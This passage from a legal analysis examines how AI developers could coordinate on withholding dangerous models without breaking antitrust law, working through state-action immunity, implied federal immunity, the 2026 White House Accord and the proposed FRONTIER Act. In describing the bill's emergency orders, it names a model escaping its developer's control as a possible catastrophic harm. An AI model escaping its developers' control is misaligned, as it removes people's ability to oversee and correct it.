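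The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies initially signed, including Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to define when a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. A company that broke its promise faced no penalty except embarrassment. The commitments were promises to limit output, but each company chose its own thresholds and published its own safety framework, and no company's duty to stop depended on what happened to a rival's model.

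Under the federal testing agreements, each company deals with the government separately, and the companies make no common promise. In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would give government researchers access to its major new models before and after release, and the researchers would suggest safety improvements. The announcement did not describe any power to block a release.

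President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed several agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for giving the government access to new models. A developer could ask the government whether a model's cyber capabilities were advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model," which the director of the National Security Agency decides. If they were, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that a draft had allowed 90 days and that the president put off signing it after industry objected.

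The order could slow some releases. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Skadden, advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should leave room for the 30 days. However, the order expressly rules out using this part to create a mandatory license. Outsiders could not tell how the framework would work in practice. On September 9 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter that asked the president to release the framework and objected to a confidential process.

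The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, while others at the meeting, including Microsoft's chief executive, did not. The signers agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team check these controls, to work with an independent outside auditor, and to put a committee of independent board members in charge of oversight. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord "morally binding," but it is not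 legally enforceable.

None of this protects the companies from antitrust liability. The June order does not mention the word "antitrust" and disclaims any intention to create rights enforceable in court. The 2023 and Seoul commitments contain no antitrust clause either. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord at length, including the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," but reports no promise of antitrust protection.

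The administration had shown earlier in the year that it knew such protection comes from Congress, which can change antitrust law. In a proposal unrelated to safety, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026) suggested that Congress consider letting copyright holders negotiate payment from AI companies as a group "without incurring antitrust liability." The White House could not have granted the same protection in an accord.

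### When parallel promises become an agreement

A company that makes a promise to the government has not necessarily promised anything to its competitors. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a suburban cinema in Baltimore sued several film distributors that had all refused to supply it with new films. The Supreme Court held that similar behavior does not by itself prove an agreement, since each distributor could have had its own business reasons. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Court said that a plaintiff needs evidence that tends to rule out independent action and shows "a conscious commitment to a common scheme." A judge looking at parallel safety promises would therefore want to know whether each company would have made its promise if the others had refused.

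A developer that separately promises a government to hold back dangerous models, whatever its rivals do, may well avoid being treated as part of an agreement with them. It can point to its own reasons for the promise, such as protecting its reputation and avoiding lawsuits. The Seoul commitments come close to this model because each company decided for itself what it would consider too dangerous. The developers' position would be weaker if they had bargained with each other over a common number of days and then signed identical letters on the same afternoon.

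The Accord differs because all six executives signed one document. A plaintiff could plausibly argue that they made an agreement with each other as well as with the president. Voluntariness would not be a defense. The oil companies' plan was also "wholly voluntary," and the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the participants still seemed to feel at least a moral obligation to buy. Trump's description of the Accord as morally binding could help a plaintiff make the same point.

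The Accord does not obviously restrain trade, because a promise to hire an auditor does not keep any model off the market. The regular meetings on standards are riskier. If the companies used them to agree on how dangerous a model must be before its developer holds it back, they would have moved from joint controls to a pacing agreement, which the president's signature on the original Accord would not cover.

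The risk is greatest when companies make their promises conditional on each other. Suppose each of three developers tells a White House official that it will withhold its failed models if the other two do the same, and the official reports back that everyone has said yes. A federal appeals court considered a similar exchange in *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000). The retailer had asked toy manufacturers not to sell warehouse clubs the same products it carried. Several were reluctant to give up those sales unless their competitors did too, so the retailer passed assurances between them. The court upheld the FTC's finding that the manufacturers had agreed with each other, though they had communicated through their customer.

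An official who carried assurances between AI developers would have a better motive than a retailer trying to weaken its competition. But the inference about the developers would be much the same, because each would give up sales only on the understanding that its rivals would too. A public statement is less risky than an exchange of assurances. When Anthropic says it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did, it describes its own policy, which doesn't require anyone's acceptance. The plaintiffs in *Buist*, however, treat such public statements as offers and acceptances.

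The antitrust risk of sharing an auditor depends largely on what the auditor does with the results. If three developers separately hire the same laboratory, and it reports to each only on that developer's own model, they have little more than a common supplier. If their contracts require the laboratory to tell the others about a failure, or require each developer to stop when its model fails, the matching terms start to look like the plan in *Interstate Circuit*. Using a federal testing center instead of a private laboratory would keep sensitive results from rivals, but it would not legalize a side agreement about what to do with a model that fails.

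### A procedure that lowers the risk

Before the first meeting, the companies should ask the agency in writing what it wants from them and which statute, if any, gives it power to approve their conduct. If it cannot name one, they should assume they have only its encouragement. They can also ask the Justice Department to review the plan.

An official should set the agenda, chair every meeting and keep the minutes. Antitrust lawyers should attend and stop any discussion of prices, customers, launch dates or plans for training new models. The companies should not continue the discussion alone afterwards. The board that dealt with Arnott demanded something similar in April 1935. It wanted one of its representatives to attend every stabilization meeting and every part of the industry to have a say before any decision. Arnott's group considered these conditions quite impossible.

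Each company should then send its comments to the agency separately and decide alone whether to make a commitment. Its managers should write down their reasons, ideally before they learn what the other companies have decided. If the company makes a commitment, it should sign its own document, in its own words, and keep the right to change or withdraw the commitment without asking a competitor. It should give its test results to the government in confidence, and officials should not pass one company's results or release plans to another.

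These steps help a company that acted independently prove that it did. They do not protect companies that agreed to limit output. A lawyer's presence does not make such an agreement lawful, and careful minutes of the meeting may become the plaintiff's strongest evidence. The steps also cannot prevent a lawsuit. At most, they improve a company's chances of having the case dismissed early or winning it later.

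### The 90-day case at the White House

If the president invited the three developers to the White House, they might sign a joint pledge to withhold for 90 days any model that fails their shared test. That pledge would be a written agreement to limit output, and the president's invitation would not protect them from their customers' lawsuits.

Under the June order, a developer can give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model and explain the resulting delay as its own decision to take part in a federal program. But the order sets no waiting period for a model that fails a test, so if the three developers agreed among themselves to hold back such a model for 90 days, they could not attribute the delay to the order.

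The three companies would be much safer if each wrote its own letter to the government. One might promise to withhold a failed model for 90 days, another for 60, and the third until its own safety staff had fixed the problem. Each would use its own test or send its model separately to the federal testing center. They could also jointly lobby Congress to require everyone to delay for 90 days.

But separate letters give the developers much less assurance about each other. Suppose one company's model fails and, on the fortieth day of its delay, a rival announces that it is withdrawing its promise and releasing a similar model. The first company can complain to the White House or release its model too. If it calls the rival and they agree to wait out the remaining 50 days, they have made the kind of agreement that the separate letters were meant to avoid.

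## Obtaining protection through state supervision

A state can give developers immunity from federal antitrust law, known as state-action immunity, even when they jointly hold back a product. An official's encouragement cannot provide this immunity, and the state must do much more than give permission.

### Raisins and wine

The doctrine comes from a case about limiting output. In 1940, growers in one part of California produced almost all the raisins eaten in the United States and nearly half the world's crop. Under a state law, ten producers could ask for a plan to control how their crop reached the market. A state commission, with eight of its nine members appointed by the governor, held a hearing on the request. A committee drawn largely from the growers' nominees then drafted a plan. The commission held another hearing and could change the plan before approving it.

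The 1940 plan let each grower sell only 30% of their crop freely. The rest went into pools that the committee controlled, and selling raisins outside the plan was a crime. The price growers received rose from $45 a ton to at least $55 as soon as the plan took effect.

A grower and packer named Brown sued over the raisin plan. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the plan would have violated the Sherman Act if the growers had set it up by private contract. But the plan got its force from the legislature's command, and the Court found nothing in the Act's text or history to suggest that Congress, which had directed the Act at individuals and corporations, meant to stop a state from regulating. The Court added that a state cannot give companies immunity simply "by authorizing them to violate" the Act.

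A California law on wine prices did not meet that standard. Producers and wholesalers had to file prices with the state, and a wholesaler that charged less could be fined or lose its license. In July 1978 the state accused Midcal Aluminum, a distributor, of selling 27 cases of Gallo wine below the filed price. Midcal admitted the sales but challenged the law.

In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court set out the two-part test for this protection that courts still use. The state must have clearly expressed a policy to restrain competition in the way at issue ("clear articulation"), and the state itself must supervise the policy ("active supervision"). California met the first requirement because its law plainly allowed wine producers to control resale prices. It failed the second because it enforced the prices without setting them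 or reviewing whether they were reasonable, so the Court treated the arrangement as essentially private price fixing.

The wine pricing scheme failed even though wholesalers were required to charge the filed prices. A law that made developers keep whatever pause they had arranged among themselves would have the same defect. A court might also order the state to stop enforcing it, as the California court did with the wine law in a decision the Supreme Court upheld.

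### What the legislature has to write

In *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how clear a state's policy has to be. Georgia let local hospital authorities buy and lease hospitals. The authority in Albany, Georgia, already owned one of the two hospitals in its county and arranged to buy the other. Together the two had 86% of the market for acute care provided to commercial health plans in the surrounding six counties. The lower courts found the purchase immune, reasoning that the legislature must have expected that such purchases could reduce competition.

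The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Any corporation can buy property, and most of the purchases that Georgia's law allowed would harm no one. The law therefore did not show that Georgia wanted its hospital authorities to buy out their competitors.

A legislature does not have to list every effect of a law in advance, as long as the loss of competition is the ordinary result of the power it grants. The Court gave zoning as an example, since a city that regulates the size and spacing of billboards necessarily protects existing billboards from some newcomers. A state also does not have to force companies to take part. In *Southern Motor Carriers v. United States* (1985), the Court rejected the argument that a state's policy is clear only if it compels the conduct.

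A law that encouraged developers to "cooperate on AI safety" would probably be too vague to protect the 90-day case. Developers can cooperate in many ways without delaying anything, just as a hospital authority can buy a clinic without creating a monopoly. The legislature should state in the law that competing developers may agree to withhold models, and that it accepts the resulting loss of competition.

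### What officials have to do

Companies have more often failed the supervision requirement. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992), the FTC had accused six of the country's largest title insurers of price fixing. Title insurers protect buyers and lenders against defects in the ownership of property. The insurers used state-licensed "rating bureaus" to set common fees for searching property records. The bureaus filed these fees with state insurance offices, and they took effect unless officials rejected them within a set period, such as 30 days.

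State officials seldom examined fee filings closely. Wisconsin's insurance commissioner asked for evidence to justify a 1971 filing and did not receive it until 1978, while the fees stayed in force. Montana officials let new fees take effect immediately on the understanding that the bureau would send profit data later, but there was no evidence that it ever did.

A federal appeals court thought it was enough that the states had programs with staff, funding and legal powers. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the "mere potential for state supervision" could not replace an actual decision by the state. Wisconsin and Montana themselves, along with 34 other states, had asked the Court not to interpret the immunity broadly. They wanted to be able to regulate an industry without accidentally exempting it from federal antitrust law.

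Under *Ticor*, companies can file every document the law requires and still be denied antitrust immunity because their regulator never studied the filings. Customers' suits for treble damages had already led the insurers in that case to abandon the rating bureaus before the FTC filed its complaint in 1985. Thirteen years after *Ticor*, the FTC (2005) denied immunity to an association of about 93 Kentucky moving companies that filed joint rates, again because the state had not actively supervised them.

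The supervisor must also be independent of the industry. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but six of its eight members had to be practicing dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competition, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth or selling whitening products. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the board's claim of immunity in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Because dentists controlled the board, it needed supervision by other state officials, which it had not received.

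The Court listed only a few requirements that apply in every case. The supervisor must review the substance of the private decision, have the power to veto or change it, and actually make a decision. The supervisor also cannot be an active market participant. Beyond this, whether supervision is adequate depends on the circumstances.

### A procedure for a state

To protect pacing agreements, a state would first pass a statute that names the conduct it protects, such as an agreement among developers to delay any model that fails a state-approved test for dangerous capabilities. The statute should also exempt that conduct from the state's own antitrust law, because state-action immunity shields conduct only from federal antitrust law.

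The legislature would put an official or agency in charge and keep developers out of the decision. According to FTC staff guidance (2015) for boards that license occupations, a person who temporarily leaves an occupation to serve on its board is still a market participant. Members of an industry can also control a board without a majority. For example, if three of a board's seven members are electricians and new rules need five votes, the electricians have a veto. An AI agency would have the same problem if it were run by engineers on leave from the developers. The agency could still invite developers to give evidence.

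Developers would submit a draft of their agreement and wait for a decision, since FTC staff believe that supervision must come before the restraint takes effect. Officials would examine the test, the pass mark and the length of the delay. They should hold a hearing where customers and smaller competitors can object, and they need the power to reject or rewrite the agreement. After *Ticor*, the statute should treat an agreement as refused if officials miss a deadline, rather than let it take effect automatically.

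The officials should explain their decision in writing. If a customer later sues, the developers can show the judge what the officials considered, which is quicker and more convincing than relying on witnesses' memories.

One approval at the start may not be enough. *Ticor* quotes an earlier decision that requires officials to review "particular anticompetitive acts," and a plaintiff could argue that every withheld model is a separate act. The legal protection would be more secure if officials confirmed each delay when a model fails and reconsidered the whole agreement from time to time as tests become outdated.

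### What the state AI laws authorize

California's frontier AI laws were not designed to provide this protection. CalMatters' bill-tracking page *SB 813* (2026) summarizes the state's earlier Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires each large developer to publish and follow its own safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices."

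A developer might argue that the last phrase invites rivals to agree on a pause. This argument is weak after *Phoebe Putney*, because a company can follow a common practice without promising its competitors to withhold anything. The duty CalMatters describes also falls on each developer separately and does not involve an official who approves or changes agreements between them.

SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026. By January 1, 2028, a state agency must take steps toward selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations," which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency will also convene working groups to help identify standards. The official summary of the law does not mention agreements among developers. A verification organization could provide good evidence about a model that failed a test, but a private one could not supervise a pacing agreement, because the state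 must make the decision.

An early version of SB 813 included what the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described as "civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model" that a private organization had certified. This immunity might have helped a developer whose chatbot injured someone, but it would not have helped developers accused of harming their customers by keeping a model off the market. The summary of the final law does not mention it.

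Some drafts of SB 813 would have taken effect only if the legislature also passed AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors. But rules about who may audit a developer do not authorize competitors to agree on what happens if one of them fails an audit.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also places its duties on individual developers. To rely on it or on Illinois' SB 315 for protection, a company would have to point to statutory language that lets competitors jointly withhold models and to an official who reviews their agreements. A duty to publish a plan, report an incident or undergo an audit would not be enough, since a company can meet these duties without consulting a rival.

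### The experience of hospitals

Some states have used supervision to protect hospital mergers. A certificate of public advantage is a state's approval of a merger or other collaboration that might otherwise violate antitrust law. The hospitals apply to the state, which weighs the expected benefits against the loss of competition. If the state approves, it usually sets conditions, such as limits on prices or profits, and the hospitals report to officials for years afterwards. According to *No State Action Antitrust Immunity for North Carolina Dental Board*, a law firm's analysis, the dental decision also has implications for how states supervise these certificates. If a state collected the hospitals' reports but never examined them, the hospitals would be in much the same position as the title insurers.

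The two main hospitals in Asheville, North Carolina, combined under a certificate in the 1990s and became Mission Health. The state limited the new system's profit margin and cost growth. In 2015 the legislature repealed the certificate law, but the hospitals stayed merged. Mission kept its dominant position without the supervision that had justified it, and HCA, a large for-profit hospital company, bought it in 2019. In a 2022 policy paper, FTC staff advised states against using certificates, citing research that found substantial price increases at hospitals after supervision ended.

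A pause is much easier to undo than a merger. If California stopped supervising the 90-day agreement, the developers could release their models the next day. They would need to stop following the agreement at once, because they would lose their immunity.

The limits on Mission included a cap on its profit margin, but such a cap does not directly control prices, because a hospital that spends more can charge more without increasing its margin. Officials supervising developers should therefore control what hurts customers most directly, which in the 90-day case is the length of the delay and the range of models it covers.

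### One state and a national market

*Parker* gives some support to a state that regulates a product sold mainly elsewhere. Between 90% and 95% of California's raisins went to other states or abroad, and the program was still immune. But Brown had also argued that the program interfered with interstate trade, which the Constitution's Commerce Clause puts under Congress's control. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument partly because it saw the program as regulating a "state industry of local concern." A judge might find it hard to describe frontier AI that way, even though several leading developers are based in California.

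Later cases suggest that a state has more freedom to regulate what people sell within its borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, although most of the affected farms were in other states. California could argue that a ban on selling failed models to Californians is similar. A California law that controlled when a developer could release a model in Texas would be more vulnerable. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court struck down a Connecticut law that tied brewers' prices there to their prices in neighboring states, partly because it controlled sales outside Connecticut.

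Other states' antitrust laws create a separate difficulty, because California's approval of an agreement does not change them. An attorney general or a customer in New York or Texas might sue under that state's law and argue that California had no right to decide what people there could buy. The developers could ask several states to approve the same agreement. Tennessee and Virginia did something like this when they jointly oversaw the 2018 merger that created Ballad Health, a hospital system on both sides of their border. Coordinating dozens of states would be much harder, and they might disagree. If California approved a delay of 90 days and New York approved only 30, the developers could not rely on New York's approval for the last 60.

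Congress can also override a state's AI law, and the federal executive branch has been hostile to these laws. In *Parker*, by contrast, federal officials helped draft the raisin program, and a federal corporation lent it more than $5 million. The Court declined to say whether the program would have conflicted with federal farm law without that support.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving certain federal broadband funds. The order does not repeal any state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court that a state's law is invalid.

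Congress has been less willing to act against the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Democrats won full control of six more states in the November 2026 elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expected in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states might move faster than Congress. They also reported that the sponsor of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting it to override only state laws less strict than the bill.

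Developers should still plan for the possibility that a state law fails. If a court suspended the law, they could no longer count on immunity for keeping their promises to each other. They could write their agreement so that it ends automatically if this happens.

Officials also need enough technical knowledge to make their own decisions. The standard in *Ticor* is fairly forgiving, since a court asks whether the policy is really the state's and does not judge its quality. The Supreme Court left room for methods such as sampling and for an occasional lapse. But officials cannot exercise independent judgment over what they cannot question. A Connecticut official in *Ticor* testified that he had carefully reviewed a 20% fee increase but had no authority to challenge some expenses he considered quite high. An official supervising an AI safety agreement would be in a similar position if he had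 to accept the developers' test results because he could not run the test himself.

Many of the people who understand these tests work for developers, so they cannot be put in control. A state could instead hire its own specialists or pay an outside laboratory for advice, as long as officials make the final decision. Those officials would also have to work quickly. SB 813 gives California almost 16 months for the first steps toward choosing verification organizations, and a 90-day delay would end long before then.

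### The 90-day case in California

Suppose California passes a law that lets competing developers agree to delay models that fail a dangerous-capability test, and puts a commissioner with no ties to the industry in charge. Three developers submit a draft agreement. After a public hearing, the commissioner accepts their test but removes a clause that would have let them see each other's detailed results. She also shortens the delay to 60 days, which she can extend to 90 if the developer has not fixed the danger. She publishes her reasons, and the developers sign the revised version.

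Some months later, one developer's model fails a laboratory test. The laboratory sends the results to the commissioner, who checks them and confirms the delay a week later. A customer in San Francisco sues under the Sherman Act. The developers can show the judge a statute that permits this kind of delay, a decision that changed their original plan, and an order about this particular model. They have a good chance of getting the federal claim dismissed early.

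They would have a much worse chance if the law had approved their draft automatically after 30 days and the commissioner had never read it. They could also lose their protection by changing the agreement themselves. If they privately agreed on a stricter pass mark the following year, any delay the new mark caused would be their own arrangement.

Customers outside California are a bigger problem. If the law covers only sales within the state but the developers withhold the model everywhere, they have gone beyond what California authorized. In the earlier calculation, 10 million subscribers across the country won $90 million after trebling. If 12% of them lived in California, roughly the state's share of the national population, the other 88% could still claim about $79 million.

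California could try to authorize the delay nationwide. The immunity might then block federal claims from subscribers everywhere, as it did for raisins shipped to other states. But the developers would first have to defend the law against a Commerce Clause challenge. Even if they won, some subscribers could sue under their own states' antitrust laws.

The state could also forbid every developer to sell a failed model in California for 90 days, without any agreement among them. The developers would be obeying the law, and the ban would also bind a rival that had refused to sign an agreement. But in the other 49 states, each company would again have to decide alone whether to hold back a failed model, and a competitor could release its own there immediately.

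## Relying on federal regulation to displace antitrust law

A federal rule applies in all 50 states, so developers would not have to persuade each state separately. Federal regulation can also protect companies from antitrust suits even when Congress never mentioned antitrust law. Courts sometimes infer that Congress meant a federal agency's rules to apply instead of antitrust law when the agency closely controls some conduct and antitrust suits over that conduct would interfere with its work. Lawyers call this implied immunity. Courts are reluctant to find it, and in December 2026 no federal agency had the kind of control over AI models that would support it.

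### How the test developed

The test comes mainly from disputes about stock trading. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on private telephone lines to member firms of the New York Stock Exchange. In 1959 the exchange told its members to disconnect him and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court said in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) that such a boycott would ordinarily be illegal per se.

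The exchange replied that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 had made it responsible for policing its members. The Court accepted that this duty might justify some restraints but said judges should infer an exception to antitrust law "only to the minimum extent necessary" to make the securities statute work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, could change the exchange's general rules but could not review how the exchange applied them to a particular dealer. The Court refused immunity because, without an antitrust court, nobody would have checked what the exchange did to Silver.

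The exchange won the next case. Its members charged fixed commissions on trades under $500,000, and a small investor sued them for price fixing. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court found implied immunity because Congress had given the SEC direct power over commission rates and the SEC had used it for years. The SEC had just abolished fixed commissions, but it might want to allow them again, and if a court had prohibited them, the exchange would then face conflicting rules.

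In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court drew the modern test from these decisions. Sixty investors accused ten investment banks of conspiring over the sale of new shares in several hundred technology companies. They said the banks sold popular shares only to buyers who promised to buy more later at rising prices, pay unusually high commissions, or also take less attractive shares. The Court asked whether the securities laws were "clearly incompatible" with an antitrust suit over these practices. It considered whether the securities regulator had authority over the conduct, whether it used that authority, whether securities and antitrust law might impose conflicting requirements, and whether the conduct lay squarely within the area Congress wanted the regulator to oversee.

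The Court easily resolved the questions of authority, use and subject matter. The SEC could forbid, permit or limit every practice the investors complained about. It had written detailed rules on how banks may sell new shares and had taken action against banks that broke them. Share offerings are also central to the markets the SEC regulates.

The risk of conflict was harder to show, because the Court assumed that the SEC disapproved of the practices too. But lawful and unlawful selling were hard to tell apart. A bank may ask how many shares a customer hopes to own in the longer term, for example, but may not demand a promise to buy more as soon as trading begins. Juries in different cities might draw the line in different places, so banks might avoid useful conduct that the SEC allowed. The Court also saw less need for antitrust suits because the SEC had to consider competition and injured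 investors could sue under the securities laws.

The banks never faced a trial, but they had to wait more than five years after the investors sued to learn that they had immunity.

### Savings clauses and *Trinko*

Congress can rule out implied immunity by including a savings clause, a provision that a new statute leaves certain existing laws unchanged. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which made local telephone companies share their networks with new competitors, has a savings clause under which nothing in the Act may "modify, impair, or supersede the applicability of any of the antitrust laws."

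The Supreme Court applied that clause in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A New York law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T claimed that Verizon was filling rivals' orders badly in order to keep customers from leaving. The Court said that such detailed regulation would otherwise have made the case a good candidate for implied immunity, but the savings clause ruled it out.

Verizon won anyway. Antitrust law seldom obliges a company to help its competitors, and the Court saw little reason to extend that duty when regulators had already investigated Verizon and made it pay. Regulation can therefore help a defendant that has no immunity, because a judge may consider it when deciding what antitrust law requires. *Trinko* would probably offer little protection to a pacing agreement, though, because it concerned one company's treatment of its rivals, and the Court described collusion between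 competitors as "the supreme evil of antitrust."

The wording of a savings clause also matters. Justice Thomas, dissenting in *Credit Suisse*, pointed out that the securities statutes preserved all other "rights and remedies," which he took to include antitrust suits, but the majority still found immunity. It is much harder for a court to find immunity when the clause names the antitrust laws, as the one in *Trinko* did.

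### AI regulation in December 2026

AI developers would fail the *Credit Suisse* test under existing law. On December 2, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described an "absence of comprehensive federal legislation." No statute gave an agency general authority over when developers release their models, so no agency could have a record of using that authority. Federal testing was voluntary. Without a regulatory statute, it is also hard to say that pacing lies within an area Congress wanted an agency to control.

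The administration had tried to shape AI policy without new legislation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the FTC sought comment in July on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as "impliedly preempted" if they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. That theory concerns state laws, and EPIC disputes the FTC's power to apply it even there. The theory would not help a company accused of violating the Sherman Act, because implied immunity depends on what Congress intended.

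### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would require them to report critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours. Larger developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The largest would need an independent verification organization, licensed by a new under secretary of commerce, to assess whether their precautions were adequate.

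The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders. If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk," the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of several ways, such as through a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

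If the bill passed, Congress would clearly have chosen to regulate catastrophic risk from frontier models, and an agency would have the power to stop a dangerous model. But the Secretary would direct each order at a named developer. The bill does not let any official approve or rewrite an agreement between developers, which is what a plaintiff would challenge. A court could treat this gap like the one in *Silver*, where the SEC had authority over the exchange but not over the decision that hurt the dealer. The agency would also start without a record of using its powers, and might never need to issue an emergency order.

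A conflict with antitrust law is also hard to find, because a developer could obey every order and file every report without promising its rivals anything. A private agreement might even work against the regulator, because the Secretary must lift an order once the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If a developer fixed its model on day 20, the Secretary would have to lift the order, but the 90-day agreement would keep the model off the market for another 70 days.

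The bill contains neither an antitrust exemption nor an antitrust savings clause, so developers could still argue for implied immunity. Plaintiffs could reasonably answer that the drafters gave verification organizations immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models those organizations had assessed, but gave developers no comparable immunity. The bill also does not tell the Secretary to consider competition between developers when issuing an order, and it gives customers no remedy for an unjustified delay, so two of the features that reassured the Court in *Credit Suisse* are missing. Even if a court found immunity from federal antitrust law, the bill preserves generally applicable state laws, presumably including state antitrust laws.

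The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan published an outline of a revised version on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was not yet available. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revision would widen incident reporting and add audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The government would learn more about how fast developers were moving, but none of the reported changes would let it approve an agreement to slow down.

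### The Senate proposal

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill on catastrophic risks. Semafor reported in September that their draft was not public. No text appeared to have been published by early December, so outsiders could not check it for a savings clause.

The reported terms resemble the FRONTIER Act in the relevant respects. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the senators were considering a duty to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was meeting this duty and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a model's release. A developer might argue that a joint pause is a reasonable precaution, but it can usually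 pause alone.

The power to block a release may have been one of the obstacles. Newsquawk, relaying a Punchbowl report based on unnamed sources, said Anthropic had objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to restrain developers.

President Trump could also veto any bill, and he suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but they will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto on their own.

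### A law that orders each developer to stop

Developers would need immunity much less if Congress ordered each of them to hold back dangerous models, because companies that obey the same law have not agreed with each other. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), where landlords claimed that a city's rent controls were a form of price fixing. The Court found no agreement for the Sherman Act to forbid, because the city had imposed the rent limits on the landlords.

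A federal mandate is safer still, because Congress wrote the Sherman Act and can require conduct that the Act might otherwise discourage. One example would be the permanent ban on developing superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in September to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards.

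In the 90-day case, Congress could forbid developers from releasing a model within 90 days after it fails a federal test. Unlike a California ban, this law would bind every developer in the country. Subscribers might still be unhappy with the delay, but they could not attribute it to a conspiracy.

The developers would be protected only while they did what the law required. If they privately agreed to wait 120 days instead of 90, the extra month would cost subscribers $10 million under the assumptions in the earlier calculation, and trebled damages would be $30 million. The developers could also face antitrust liability for agreeing that none of them would ask the government to end a delay early. And if Congress ordered them to use whatever test the industry chose, a plaintiff could still challenge their private agreement on the test, as with California's wine prices.

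An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have a similar effect for a single developer. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days without renewal. But neither order would bind a rival with an equally dangerous model unless that rival was helping the first developer evade the order or had built its model substantially from the restricted one. Otherwise, the Secretary would have to issue the rival a separate order. If the two companies instead agreed to both stop whenever either received an order, the rival's pause would result from a private agreement.

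### A regulator that approves a joint plan

Implied immunity matters most when an agency approves an agreement that the companies made themselves. Suppose Congress let the Secretary of Commerce approve, reject or change pacing agreements, and the three developers submitted their plan. The Secretary studied the test, shortened the delay and approved the rest. Like the investor in *Gordon*, a customer who then sued would be asking a jury to punish conduct that the responsible agency had allowed. The developers would have a strong claim to immunity unless the statute contained an antitrust savings clause.

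*Silver* suggests that approving the general plan might not be enough. If the Secretary had no power to review how the developers applied the test to a particular model, a company could argue that its rivals had misused the plan to keep its product off the market. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the Secretary to confirm each delay.

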